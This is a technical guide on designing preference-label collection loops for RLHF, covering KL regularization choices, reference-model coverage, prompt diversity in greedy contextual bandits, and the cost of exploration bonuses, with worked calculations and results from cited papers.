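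Total variation is a poor choice for greedy collection. Its penalty rises by 1/η for each unit of probability moved from one response to another, however much has already moved. The optimal policy therefore leaves a response's probability unchanged if its reward is less than 1/η below the best, and stops sampling it if the gap is larger. A small error near that threshold can end all sampling of a good response, as in an ordinary greedy bandit. Pure chi-squared is safe for η up to 2, because it stops sampling a response only if its estimated reward is at least 2/η below the average that sets the cutoff. At larger η, it needs a separate source of varied responses.

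Forward KL is much better than reverse KL at continuing to sample unlucky responses. With rewards between 0 and 1, every response keeps at least 1/(1 + η) of its reference probability under forward KL, compared with e^(−η) under reverse KL. At η = 20, the average wait before the next trial of B is 21 rounds instead of 22,000. The permanent drawback is that forward KL also keeps sampling responses that really are worse.

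Forward KL's weakness is that when η is above 1, it sets no fixed limit on how much a rare response's probability can rise. That helps if the response is as good as the reward model predicts, but the same policy would also give a probability of about 0.9 to a nonsensical response that the reward model wrongly scores at 1. Zhao and colleagues point out that forward KL stays finite even when a policy uses responses the reference never gives, whereas reverse KL becomes infinite.

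Adding the two KL penalties ensures that every response keeps at least 1/(1 + η) of its reference probability and that none gains more than a factor of e^η. At η = 20, which matches reverse KL at η = 10 near the reference, the sum gives B a probability of 0.064, compared with 0.0067 under reverse KL. On the earlier prompt, it gives the better response 0.89 instead of 0.98. For a lab worried about losing responses after a few unlucky labels, this is the most promising alternative to reverse KL, but Wu and colleagues tested it only on problems with ten possible responses. With a language model, the lab can estimate the forward term by generating a set of reference responses once and scoring them under the current policy throughout the run.

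## Check that the reference model can produce good responses

Greedy sampling learns only from responses that some policy in the loop generates, and regularization keeps those policies close to the reference. Suppose the reference policy gives a good answer to some prompt with probability one in a million. That answer is within the model's support because its probability isn't zero, but a lab would need about a million draws on that prompt to see it once. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that language models give every sequence of tokens a nonzero probability, so the useful question is what a model produces within a finite budget.

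The last two columns of the table give the highest probability that greedy sampling can assign to a good response under any fitted reward with values between 0 and 1.

| Reference probability | Draws for a 95% chance of seeing one | Pairs that include one, out of 20,000 reference pairs | Highest probability at η = 1 | Highest probability at η = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 299 | 398 | 0.027 | 0.996 |
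| 0.001 | 2,995 | 40 | 0.0027 | 0.96 |
| 0.000001 | 3 million | 0.04 | 0.0000027 | 0.022 |

In the last row, a round of 20,000 prompts will almost certainly produce no comparison that includes a good response. The reward model may still score a good response correctly if labels on other responses reveal what makes it good.

### The coverage coefficient

Zhao and colleagues, in their 2024 analysis of KL-regularized bandits, measure how far labels on reference responses determine all the other rewards. Their *coverage coefficient* D is the smallest number for which

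[r(x, a) − r′(x, a)]² ≤ D² × (average of [r − r′]² over prompts and reference responses)

for every two candidate reward functions r and r′, every prompt x and every response a that the reference can give. When D is small, two candidates that agree on typical reference responses must agree everywhere. The average runs over prompts as well, so labels on one prompt can help with another. Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so the version for preferences allows a constant to be subtracted for each prompt and uses the variance among reference responses instead of the average square.

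Suppose the reward is linear, r(x, a) = θᵀφ(x, a), where φ is a vector of d known features. Let Σ be the average of φφᵀ over prompts and reference responses. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives

D² ≤ the largest value of φ(x, a)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ(x, a).

For comparisons, we subtract from φ its average over reference responses to the same prompt. The quantity on the right is large when a response's features point in a direction in which reference responses rarely vary. Its average over reference responses is exactly d, so its maximum is at least d. A well-designed sampling policy can keep D² on the order of d.

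A reference model can cover a response well even if it rarely produces it. Suppose there are 20 independent features, each present in half of the reference responses, and the reward is the fraction present. A response with all 20 has a probability of about one in a million, but D² is only about 20, because ordinary responses are enough to learn how much each feature adds to the reward. If the reward of that rare response were unrelated to the rewards of all other responses, D² would be about a million.

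### Two stages of collection

Zhao and colleagues use D to analyze a loop with only two rounds and no exploration bonus.

1. Draw m prompts, sample two reference responses to each, and have annotators compare them.
2. Fit a reward function and compute the regularized optimum for it.
3. Draw n more prompts, sample two responses to each from this intermediate policy, and collect the comparisons.
4. Refit the reward function to all the labels and output its regularized optimum.

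To get within order ε of the best J, it is enough to take

m of order η² D² e^B log(N/δ)  and  n of order (η/ε) e^B log(N/δ),

where B is the largest possible reward and N is the number of candidate reward functions.

The first stage must make the fitted reward accurate to within 1/η on every response. After m reference comparisons, the average squared error is about 1/m, so the squared error on any single response is at most about D²/m. Setting m = η²D² reduces this bound to 1/η². Since the policy multiplies reward errors by η in the exponent, the intermediate policy is within a factor of e⁴ of every policy used to calculate the final shortfall. In the greedy proof, the corresponding factor was e^(2η). Samples from the intermediate policy therefore cover the relevant responses well. With n of these samples, the squared error is about 1/n and the shortfall is about η/n, so n = η/ε is enough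 to reduce the shortfall to about ε.

The comparisons needed for coverage are added to those needed for accuracy here, rather than multiplied by them. With η = 5, D² = 100 and ε = 0.001, the two stages need 2,500 and 5,000 comparisons, apart from constants and the shared logarithm. A lab that used only reference responses would need on the order of D²/ε comparisons, according to later work on fixed datasets by Zhao and colleagues, which comes to 500,000 here once the factor of η is included. This reduction is a stronger argument for collecting in rounds than the greedy theorems provide, and it requires only one update of the sampling policy.

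The lower bound shows that the second stage is close to optimal. For η above 4 and ε below 1/256, every algorithm needs at least order

min(η/ε, 1/ε²) × log N

labels on some problem, whether or not it uses a bonus. Once ε is below 1/η, this matches n except for constants. The bound does not show that the first stage has to cost η²D².

The first stage can require a prohibitive number of comparisons, since D depends on the worst response the reference could give, and Ji and colleagues note that it can be arbitrarily large. In the example with 20 features, the first stage needs about 2,000 comparisons at η = 10, but in the version with an unrelated response it needs 100 million. Zhao and colleagues also analyze a different measure of coverage, the largest likelihood ratio C between the reference and any policy within a certain KL divergence of it. The requirement is then of order Cη/ε, so coverage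 is again a multiplier, and they leave open whether an additive bound is possible.

### Later improvements

The optimistic algorithm in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* and Wu and colleagues' greedy loop do not need such a coverage condition, because their bounds use the eluder dimension instead of D².

In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) track how coverage changes during training. They study DPO in rounds, with both responses drawn from the current policy and rewards that are linear in known features. They measure coverage by comparing how much the features vary among the target policy's responses with how much they vary among the current policy's, in the direction where the current policy's coverage is worst. The squared error after each round is proportional to this measure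 divided by the batch size. A large enough batch moves the policy closer to the target, where coverage is better, so the next batch is more informative. The error then falls geometrically each round until it reaches a floor set by the batch size.

Let R be the largest distance from the reference to the target in parameter space, which corresponds roughly to η when rewards lie between 0 and 1. In the worst case, coverage at the start is about e^R. Any method that samples only from the reference needs on the order of e^R/ε² comparisons to estimate the parameters to within ε. The loop needs on the order of the larger of R²/ε² and e^R log(R/ε). At R = 10 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, a fixed dataset sampled from the reference needs about 2.2 million comparisons, and the loop needs about 100,000.

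But the loop's first batch has to exceed the coverage threshold, here about 22,000, or the guarantee never applies. Kim and colleagues conclude that labs may benefit from larger batches early in training, when coverage is poor, and again at the end, when they want precision. They also propose a sampler that takes half of its data from a fixed design chosen to cover every direction of the feature space. This design is similar to the varied exploration policy in Lee and colleagues' work. The sampler converges in two rounds without depending on the reference model's coverage. To build the design, though, the lab must solve an optimization problem over all possible responses to every prompt.

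### Why more labels don't fix poor coverage

In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) count labels and generated samples separately. They define coverage as the largest factor by which the optimal policy raises the probability of any response above its reference probability. Even when this factor is large, meaning coverage is poor, an optimistic algorithm need not use many labels, because the number it needs depends on the number of features and the target accuracy, not on coverage. By contrast, passive online DPO may need as many labels as the coverage factor.

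The number of samples is harder to reduce. Foster and colleagues prove that on some problems with enough features, any algorithm must either label at least an eighth of all possible responses or draw at least on the order of

min(coverage factor, e^(η/2))

samples. Their construction hides one high-reward response among many others. The algorithm may sample from any policy in its class, but almost none of these policies favors the hidden response. It can search through the policies, which takes exponentially long in the number of features, or it can keep drawing from the reference until the response turns up. Free labels don't shorten either search.

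At η = 10, e^(η/2) is only 148, but at η = 40 it is 485 million. Strong regularization avoids the search for very rare responses only because the regularized target puts little probability on them. A lab that wants them anyway would have to generate about 5 trillion tokens to find one example for each of 10,000 prompts, if each response is 500 tokens long and appears once in a million draws.

Foster and colleagues' algorithm, SpannerSampling, meets this limit up to polynomial factors. It draws many pairs of reference responses and requests labels only for pairs whose features differ enough from those already labeled, so extra draws use computation but no labels. Foster and colleagues also prove that methods which explore only by changing the training objective cannot, in the worst case, be efficient in both labels and computation, so an exploration bonus in the loss is not a substitute for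 a reference model with good coverage.

Grading partial responses can help much more. If a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, a complete solution appears about once in a million attempts. A lab that can check each step before continuing needs about two draws per step, or 40 in total. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) proves a similar result for linear models. If only the final answer earns a reward, the number of reward queries needed grows in proportion to 1/α, where α is the base model's probability of the correct response. Outside the base model's effective range, that number can be exponential in the response length. Rewarding each token removes this exponential dependence.

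### Whether training finds responses the base model almost never gives

Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checked answers. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If training only raises the probability of answers the base model can already produce, the base model's pass@k should catch up with the trained model's as k grows.

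Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the base model overtakes the trained model as the number of responses sampled per problem (k) grows. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 points at k = 128. Lucky guesses don't explain much of this, since on another benchmark the base model produced at least one valid derivation for 24 of the 25 hardest problems it solved. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a smaller effect in a 14-billion-parameter model, where training raised pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. On factual questions, *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that the trained model's advantage shrank as k approached 256, which suggests that training had mainly made facts already stored in the model easier to elicit.

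In other experiments, trained models outperformed their starting models even when the starting models had many attempts. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a model to write formal program specifications. Within 256 samples, the trained model solved 33 problems that its starting model didn't, and the starting model solved one that the trained model didn't. *KARL* (2026) trained search agents, and the trained model did better with two attempts than the base model did with sixteen. These gains are real, but failing 256 times is compatible with a success probability as high as 1.2%, and failing 16 times with one as high as 17%. The results therefore show that training can make uncommon successes routine, but not that it can find responses the starting model would produce one time in a million.

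The prompt format can also create an apparent gain. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) compared a trained model with its starting model on difficult mathematics problems. Much of the trained model's advantage at large k came from sampling the starting model with a template that suppressed its reasoning. When both models used the native reasoning format, their pass@256 differed by at most 0.4 points.

The clearest test comes from Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*. They trained small language models on puzzle games in which a familiar tool sometimes stops working and the player should switch to another. They controlled how rare switching was by varying how often the training games showed it, and then applied reinforcement learning to groups of attempts at the same puzzle. The expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switched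 and won, calculated before training, predicted which of 400 runs would learn to switch. The chance of learning was one in ten with about 10 such groups, even with 35, and nine in ten with 80.

When the training games showed the switch in at most 1 of 232 relevant decisions, none of 90 runs learned it, and training reduced its already small probability by a quarter to a half. But with four to eight times as many attempts, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that appeared in 1 of 232 decisions, so whether an action is too rare to learn depends on the training budget. A strong KL penalty raised the number of successful groups needed by about half. The figure of 35 comes from these puzzles and models of at most 85 million parameters, so a lab shouldn't reuse it, but it can do the same kind of count for its own loop.

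When every attempt in a group fails, right-or-wrong rewards provide no learning signal, but preference labels still show which of two poor answers is better. In the example with 20 features, greedy sampling at η = 10 can learn each feature's value from ordinary responses and then produce the complete response about 80 times as often as the reference model does. Preference labels lose most of this advantage over right-or-wrong rewards when quality is all or nothing, as with a proof that either works or doesn't.

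### Measuring coverage before collecting labels

D is hard to calculate for a language model. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) define a related measure, the fraction of responses drawn from a target distribution that are at least N times as likely under the target as under the model. They prove that a low value is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling to succeed. A lab generally can't compute this measure either, because it doesn't know the target's probabilities, but it can count good responses directly.

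1. Take a random sample of a few hundred prompts from the pool, and add any types of prompt that matter especially.
2. Write down what counts as a good response before looking at any outputs.
3. Draw 64 responses per prompt from the reference model, with the same template, temperature and length limit that the loop will use.
4. Have people or an AI judge grade them, and have people recheck every success on prompts with only a few.
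5. Record the success rate for each prompt, and list the prompts with no success.
6. Draw more responses for the listed prompts only.

For a prompt with no success in 64 draws, the 95% upper limit on the probability of a good response is about 4.6%. This is the solution to (1 − p)^64 = 0.05, the probability at which all 64 draws would fail 5% of the time. The limit falls to 1.2% after 256 draws with no success and 0.3% after 1,024. The list will also include prompts that the model can handle, because if good responses have a probability of 1%, 64 draws will include none of them 53% of the time.

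The recheck in step 4 matters because grading errors accumulate over many draws. If all 64 responses to a prompt are bad, a judge that accepts 1% of bad responses has a 47% chance of accepting at least one, which would wrongly take the prompt off the list.

The success rates can also be used to estimate how many comparisons will include a good response. If both responses in a pair come from the reference model, about 2p of the pairs for a prompt with success rate p will include one. Summing this over all planned comparisons gives the expected number. If the total is only a handful, the reward model is unlikely to learn to recognize good responses in the first round, unless it can do so from the features of ordinary responses.

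An average success rate can hide prompts on which the reference model never produces a good response. A rate of 20% might mean that the model succeeds a fifth of the time on every prompt, which suits greedy collection well, or that it always succeeds on a fifth of the prompts and never on the rest. In the second case, more rounds of greedy sampling will mostly add comparisons on prompts that the model already answers well.

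For the prompts that still have no success, the most direct remedy is a better reference model. When choosing between checkpoints, the lab should compare their success rates over many draws, not just their prediction loss. In a graph-reasoning task, Chen and colleagues found that coverage could get worse during training while the KL divergence from the data kept improving. The lab can also fine-tune the reference on good examples before collection starts. *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026) describes types of physics problems for which none of about 8,500 samples per type earned a reward, so reinforcement learning had no successes to learn from. The researchers got the base model to write solutions by stating the right formula in the prompt. They then trained it on those solutions paired with the original problems, and this warm-up added 33 points.

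After training, the lab can repeat the draws with the new model and the same budget. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) sorts problems into those solved by both models, only the base model, only the trained model, or neither. Prompts where only the base model succeeds deserve particular attention because the loop has made good responses to them harder to find.

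## Check whether the prompts are varied enough

Varied prompts, like a KL penalty, can keep a greedy learner from getting stuck on one option. In this section, "greedy" has its ordinary bandit meaning, which is that the learner always takes the option with the highest estimate. If different options look best on different prompts, such a learner will still try several of them. Prompt variety helps without a regularizer, so it matters most to labs whose η is too large for the regularization theorems to be informative.

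Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, trace the idea to Woodroofe's 1979 work on a one-armed bandit, in which the learner sees a single number before each decision. A greedy policy achieved the best possible discounted reward in the limit where future rewards count as much as present ones. In 2013, Goldenshluger and Zeevi proved that log T is the best possible growth rate of regret for two options with independent contexts, and reached it with an algorithm that forces exploration. They reported that they could not prove that greedy choice reaches the same rate. Bastani and colleagues found a condition under which it does.

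### Covariate diversity

Describe each prompt by a vector x of d features, and suppose that option i has an average reward of x·w_i for some unknown weights w_i. The learner estimates each option's weights by least squares, using only the rounds in which it chose that option. *Covariate diversity* holds if there is a positive number λ₀ such that, for every vector u,

λ_min( average of x xᵀ × 1[x·u ≥ 0] ) ≥ λ₀.

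The average runs over all prompts, the bracket is 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise, and λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue. If u is the estimated weights of option A minus those of option B, the bracket is 1 for the prompts on which the learner chooses A. The smallest eigenvalue is positive if those prompts cover every direction of the feature space, and zero otherwise. Because the condition applies to every u, each option must keep receiving the prompts needed to estimate all of its weights, whatever the learner's current estimates are.

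For example, suppose prompts have two features. The first is +1 for code and −1 for prose, the second is +1 for experts and −1 for beginners, and the four combinations are equally common. If u = (2, 1), the learner chooses A on both kinds of coding prompt, (1, 1) and (1, −1), and B on both kinds of prose prompt. The matrix for A is

¼ × [(1, 1)(1, 1)ᵀ + (1, −1)(1, −1)ᵀ] = ½ × the identity matrix,

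so both eigenvalues are ½. No other u gives a smaller one, so λ₀ = ½. However unlucky the early labels were, each option gets half of the prompts.

If the second feature is instead a constant 1, which lets one option be better on average across all prompts, the prompts become (1, 1) and (−1, 1). For u = (0, −1), x·u is −1 on both prompts, so the learner never chooses A, the matrix is zero, and the condition fails. Bastani and colleagues note that a constant term always makes the condition fail.

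### From varied prompts to logarithmic regret

Bastani and colleagues prove that, for two options with bounded features and weights, covariate diversity keeps greedy regret to order log T if near-ties are rare. Their *margin condition* requires a constant C₀ such that, for every κ, the two options' average rewards differ by κ or less on at most a share C₀κ of prompts, not counting exact ties. The proof has three main steps.

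1. Each option receives at least a share λ₀/x_max² of the prompts on average, where x_max is the greatest length of x. In the example, this guarantees a quarter.
2. Those prompts cover every direction, so the information about every weight grows in proportion to t. The estimation error therefore shrinks like 1/√t.
3. An error of size ε changes the learner's choice only where the true gap is no larger than about ε. By the margin condition, such prompts make up a share of order ε, and each costs at most about ε. The expected loss in round t is thus of order ε², or 1/t, which adds up to log T.

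The regret caused by an error scales with the square of the error, as it does under a KL penalty, but here this is because small errors change the choice on only a few prompts. If the margin condition fails, regret can grow as fast as √T for any algorithm.

The constants are again too large to help plan a budget. In the four-prompt example, with a true weight difference of (0.4, 0.2) and reward noise of 0.5, the leading term is about 77,000 log T, which exceeds the largest possible regret until T reaches nearly three million rounds.

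### What breaks the guarantee

Bastani and colleagues simulated 1,000 random problems with two options and three features, running greedy choice and several exploring algorithms for 10,000 rounds. Greedy choice had the lowest regret when the contexts satisfied covariate diversity. When they added a constant term, greedy choice still succeeded on many of the problems, but the runs where it got stuck made its average regret grow linearly.

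A third option can also break the guarantee, even without a constant term. Suppose the learner's estimated weights for option C lie halfway between those for A and B. C's estimated reward is then the average of the other two on every prompt. It is never the highest, so the learner won't try C however varied the prompts are.

For more than two options, or with a constant term, Bastani and colleagues prove only that greedy choice succeeds with some probability, which rises with the number of initial samples and falls with the noise and the number of options. One of their examples has three options whose weight vectors point 120 degrees apart. With noise of 0.5, the simplified form of their bound gives no guarantee until each option has about 1.5 million initial samples. They say greedy choice succeeds far more often than the bounds suggest.

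Results on real data are mixed. Bastani and colleagues cite a test on 524 public datasets in which greedy choice had lower regret than a wide range of exploring algorithms on more than 400. In their own tests on four medical datasets, greedy choice did best on three and got stuck on the other. In one of the three successes, which involved choosing a dose of the blood thinner warfarin, the greedy learner never gave anyone the high dose. That dose was best for very few patients, so never giving it kept regret low over the available data. A preference loop could similarly score well on average while never learning how to answer a rare type of prompt.

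### Small random changes in the features

Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm*, point out that covariate diversity is restrictive because it implies that even the optimal policy must choose each option on a constant fraction of prompts. They instead ask how much random variation is enough if an adversary picks the contexts. In their model, each option has its own feature vector in each round, which the adversary chooses within a ball of radius 1 after seeing everything that has happened so far. Nature then adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation ρ to every feature.

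If one set of weights determines the rewards of all options, greedy choice needs no initial data, and its regret is at most of order

√(Td) / ρ²,

up to logarithms. Every choice reveals something about the shared weights, so the learner does not have to try every option. The difficulty is that the learner selects the option with the highest score, and selection reduces the variation among the chosen vectors in the direction of the current estimate. Kannan and colleagues show that the remaining variance in that direction is still at least of order ρ²/(2 log T). At T = 10,000, this is about a eighteenth of the original variance, apart from constants.

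The bound becomes informative only when T exceeds about d/ρ⁴. That is 100,000 rounds with 10 features and ρ = 0.1, and about 400 billion with 4,096 features and ρ = 0.01.

If each option has separate weights, noise alone is not enough. Kannan and colleagues construct a problem with two options, each with n initial observations. One option is better on average, but only by about as much as the estimation error that remains after n observations. With constant probability, the learner underrates the better option and then almost never tries it, although it is the right choice in a constant fraction of rounds. Enough initial observations prevent this, and the number required does not depend on T. But the number their theorem uses grows like 1/ρ¹², which is 10¹² at ρ = 0.1.

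Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2020), in *Greedy Algorithm Almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits*, compare greedy choice with the best algorithm for each problem, not only in the worst case. They assume shared weights drawn from a prior distribution, contexts drawn independently from a fixed distribution plus Gaussian noise, and a learner that updates in small batches. Under these assumptions, greedy regret averaged over the prior is within a power of log T of any other algorithm's regret on the same problem. This holds because the data from t greedy rounds are enough to simulate t/Y rounds of any other algorithm, for some factor Y. The greedy learner therefore has at least as much information after t rounds as the other algorithm has after t/Y, and chooses at least as well.

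When the noise is independent across options and there are few options, Raghavan and colleagues also improve the worst-case rate from √T to T^(1/3), up to logarithmic factors. For a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and T^(1/3) is 100. If the same noise affects every option, no algorithm can improve on √T in the worst case, even with two options.

Kim and Oh (2024), in *Local Anti-Concentration Class*, extend the guarantees to more context distributions. Their condition covers Gaussian, uniform, exponential, Cauchy and Student's t distributions, along with truncated versions. Under this condition, greedy regret in linear problems grows no faster than a power of log T.

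| Result | Source of variation | Other main assumptions | Regret, up to logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Prompts given to each option cover every direction | Two options, margin condition | log T |
| Kannan and colleagues, shared weights | Gaussian noise in each option's features | Bounded contexts | √(Td)/ρ² |
| Kannan and colleagues, separate weights | The same | Initial samples of all K options | √(TKd)/ρ² |
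| Raghavan and colleagues | Gaussian noise, which options may share | Weights drawn from a prior, batches | Close to the best algorithm's |
| Kim and Oh | A broad class of distributions | Linear rewards | A power of log T |

### Where greedy choice succeeds, so does almost anything else

*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* identifies exactly when the greedy algorithm succeeds and when it fails, for problems with finitely many contexts, options and candidate reward functions. A suboptimal policy that assigns one option to each context is *self-identifiable* if a learner can always prove it is suboptimal using only the list of candidates and the exact reward the policy earns in each context. The problem is self-identifiable if every suboptimal policy is.

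A greedy learner's regret grows at most logarithmically on self-identifiable problems. Every other problem has a decoy, a false reward function that matches the true one on every option its own best policy chooses. A greedy learner that starts with one sample of each option in each context has a positive probability of following the decoy's policy forever, so its expected regret grows linearly.

Learning can succeed without deliberate exploration when rewards are linear and contexts are varied. Suppose each option's feature vector varies independently of the others', over a set that spans all d dimensions. Any policy then encounters enough different vectors to determine every weight, so we can tell from its rewards alone whether it is optimal. Even very small variation can be enough.

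A single feature that the other options never use is enough to cause the failure. Suppose option A has features (x, 0), where x is −1 or 1, and option B always has features (0, 1). The true weights are (0.5, 1), so A earns −0.5 or 0.5 and B earns 1. A learner that believes the weights are (0.5, −1) always chooses A. Its predictions for A are correct, so nothing it observes contradicts its belief about B, and it earns 1 less per round on average than it would by choosing B. Having thousands of values of x between −1 and 1 would not help, because the learner would still always choose A.

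The paper shows that greedy choice is not the only rule that works on self-identifiable problems. Any algorithm has sublinear regret on them if it stops choosing an option once it is confident both of the option's reward and that the option is not the best. The choice of collection rule therefore matters less when prompts are varied, although one rule may still learn much faster than another. The general guarantee is very loose. With 20,000 equally common prompts, two options and a smallest difference of 0.1 between candidate reward functions, the factor multiplying log T is about 3 × 10¹⁵.

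The linearity of the reward model is as important as the variety of the prompts. If the class of possible reward functions includes every function that changes smoothly with the context and the response, greedy choice fails on almost all problems, because data on one response reveal little about distant ones. A neural reward model generalizes more than this class allows, but nobody has shown that it generalizes as reliably as a linear model with fixed features.

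### Why a large prompt set may not be varied

Reward models resemble the shared-weights setting, since one network scores every response. Suppose its score is θ·φ(x, a), where φ contains the features of prompt x and response a together. The estimated difference between responses a and b is then θ·z, where

z = φ(x, a) − φ(x, b).

Anything a prompt contributes equally to both feature vectors cancels, so a pool may cover fifty topics in ten languages without changing which of two response styles looks better. If detailed answers beat brief ones by about the same amount on every prompt, that gap is the constant term again, and the whole pool is little better than a single prompt for learning about those two styles.

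The cancellation also weakens the smoothed analysis. Bandit learners observe a numerical reward, so they can learn about the weights even from noise that affects all options equally. A preference learner can't learn from this noise because preference labels depend only on z, and the noise cancels out of z.

Pairs cause another problem, because a learner that always gives its top-rated response would produce the same response twice, leaving nothing to compare. One solution is to compare the chosen response with a fixed baseline answer to the prompt. If the difference in reward between the two is linear in the prompt's features, the Bradley-Terry model makes the loop a bandit with logistic rewards, and Bastani and colleagues extend their two-option theorem to that case. In their simulations with logistic rewards, greedy choice far outperformed an optimistic algorithm. But the theorem still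 excludes a constant term, so it doesn't cover cases where one style has a fixed advantage over the other.

Prompts drawn at random from a pool satisfy the assumption of independent contexts. The enormous number of possible texts a language model chooses among is a bigger obstacle. The theorems also assume the features are fixed, but a lab usually updates the reward model's features along with its weights.

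Varied prompts can still help a regularized loop when the penalty is weak. In the earlier example with η = 20, the learner believed that B was worse than A by 0.5 on every prompt, and only one pair in about 11,000 contained both options when the current policy generated both responses. If the learner instead believed that the two were equally good on 1% of prompts, half of the pairs on those prompts would contain both options, which is one pair in 200 overall. Whether these comparisons would correct the learner's belief about the other 99% depends on how the reward model generalizes. None of the theorems above covers varied prompts combined with a weak penalty.

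### Examine the prompts in feature space

A lab can still use the linear theory to look for a lack of variety in its prompts. The following check is an inference from covariate diversity and has no proven guarantee.

1. Choose two response styles that the loop must learn to tell apart, such as brief and detailed answers, and draw about 2,000 prompts from the pool.
2. Have the reference model answer each prompt in both styles. Take the features of both answers from the last layer of a reward model and subtract them to get z.
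3. Keep the 10 or 20 directions in which z is largest. With 4,096 features and only 2,000 prompts, more than half of the eigenvalues would otherwise be zero automatically.
4. Fit the reward weights to several random subsets of the existing labels, including small ones, because a learner is most likely to lock in early.
5. For each fit, record the share of prompts on which each style scores higher. Then average z zᵀ over the prompts that favor the less successful style, and calculate the smallest eigenvalue.

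Step 3 must not subtract the average of z, though standard software often does so by default. That average is the constant difference between the styles, so removing it can make a one-sided pool look balanced.

The shares in step 5 depend on the size of one style's average advantage relative to its spread across prompts. The table assumes that a fitted model favors detailed answers and that their advantage is normally distributed.

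| Average advantage divided by its standard deviation | Share of prompts on which brief answers score higher | Expected number in 20,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 3,170 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 455 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 27 |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.6 |

In the last row, collecting ten times as many prompts would raise the expected number only to about 6. Keeping 20,000 prompts but increasing the standard deviation by 50% would raise it to about 77.

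The eigenvalue can show a problem that the shares don't. Suppose the advantage of brief answers is b + cs, where s measures how strongly the prompt asks for brevity. If brief answers score higher only on prompts with s = 1, the learner observes only the sum b + c. The smallest eigenvalue is then zero, and even thousands of such comparisons won't determine b, the advantage on prompts that don't mention length. If half of the prompts that favor brief answers have s = 0.5 instead, the smallest eigenvalue rises to 0.04. The learner can then separate b from c, but slowly, because 0.04 is still small compared with the other eigenvalue, 1.6.

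If the prompts vary too little, the lab can add prompts instead of replacing the pool. *New Classes of the Greedy-Applicable Arm Feature Distributions* (Ichikawa, Ito and colleagues, 2024) shows that, for linear problems with few relevant features, a mixture of context distributions supports greedy choice if one of its components does. The same reasoning applies to covariate diversity, because the matrices for the components add up. If a tenth of the prompts satisfies the condition with some λ₀, the whole pool satisfies it with at least λ₀/10. But the regret bound contains 1/λ₀², so it becomes about 100 times larger. The same reward weights must also apply to the added prompts as to the rest.

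Detailed answers may really be better on every prompt, so a one-sided result does not prove that the loop is stuck. To check, the lab can label pairs that contain one answer in each style, on prompts drawn at random from the ordinary pool. If one style wins 60% of the time, 100 labels would put the result about two standard errors from an even split. If it wins 52.5% of the time, the lab would need about 1,600 labels. These labels play the same role as the initial samples that Kannan and colleagues require when options have separate weights. Collecting them is a small amount of deliberate exploration, but it requires no bonus or estimate of uncertainty.

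## Decide whether an exploration bonus is worth its cost

An exploration bonus can be worth adding only if greedy collection wastes labels. This can happen when the greedy loop never generates a good response, or when it compares a good response with one so much worse that the label provides almost no information. Poor coverage by the reference model causes the first problem, and the Bradley-Terry model itself causes the second, which some bonuses make worse.

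### One-sided comparisons carry little information

Suppose two responses differ in reward by g, so the better one wins with probability p = σ(g). The Fisher information in a label, which measures how precisely the label determines g, is p(1 − p). It is largest when g = 0 and falls roughly like e^(−g) as g grows.

| Reward gap | Better response wins | Information relative to an even match | Labels to estimate the gap to within about 0.5 |
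|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 16 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.79 | 20 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.42 | 38 |
| 4 | 98% | 1/14 | 230 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 1/746 | 12,000 |

A lab rarely needs to know the exact size of a large reward gap, unless it has to rank two good responses and has only compared each of them with a bad one. Suppose three responses have rewards of 0, 6 and 8. If annotators compare the two good responses directly, the better one wins 88% of the time, and about 7 labels put the result two standard errors from an even split. If they compare each good response only with the bad one, the good responses lose 0.25% and 0.03% of the time, and the lab needs about 4,900 labels to tell those rates apart.

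An even match can still be uninformative. If the reward is linear in known features, the information a comparison gives about the weights is p(1 − p) z zᵀ, where z is the difference between the two responses' features. Two near-copies of the same answer are evenly matched, but their z is close to zero, so comparing them gives little information.

In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trace the exponential factors in earlier sample bounds to this effect. The earlier proofs first bound the error in predicted win probabilities, then divide by the slope of σ to bound the error in reward. That slope is p(1 − p), so for rewards with a range of R, the division can inflate errors by a factor of about e^R. Chen and colleagues argue that this limitation is real and not just a result of loose proofs.

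They also tested this by running DPO for three rounds on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, using a reward model of the same size as the annotator to label the pairs. When both responses came from the latest policy, the win rate against the starting model reached 91.2%. When one came from the starting model, the win rate reached 89.4% and the average reward was clearly lower, at −2.63 instead of −0.02. (The published table swaps these two averages, but the text and the main results support this order.) At a win rate of 89.4%, a comparison with the starting model carries at most 38% of the information in an even match.

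This is a drawback of the reference responses that help greedy sampling, because they get worse relative to the policy's own responses as the policy improves. But if only a tenth of the pairs include a reference response, at most a tenth of the labels are wasted this way.

### Optimism without an uncertainty estimate

Xie and colleagues proved that a passive loop can do badly when the KL coefficient β is small. For any β below 0.18, they construct a problem with two responses in which the reference policy rarely gives the better one. With constant probability, online DPO stays at least 1/8 short of the best J in each of the first ½ exp(1/(8β)) rounds. Collecting in large batches or training on a fixed dataset doesn't help.

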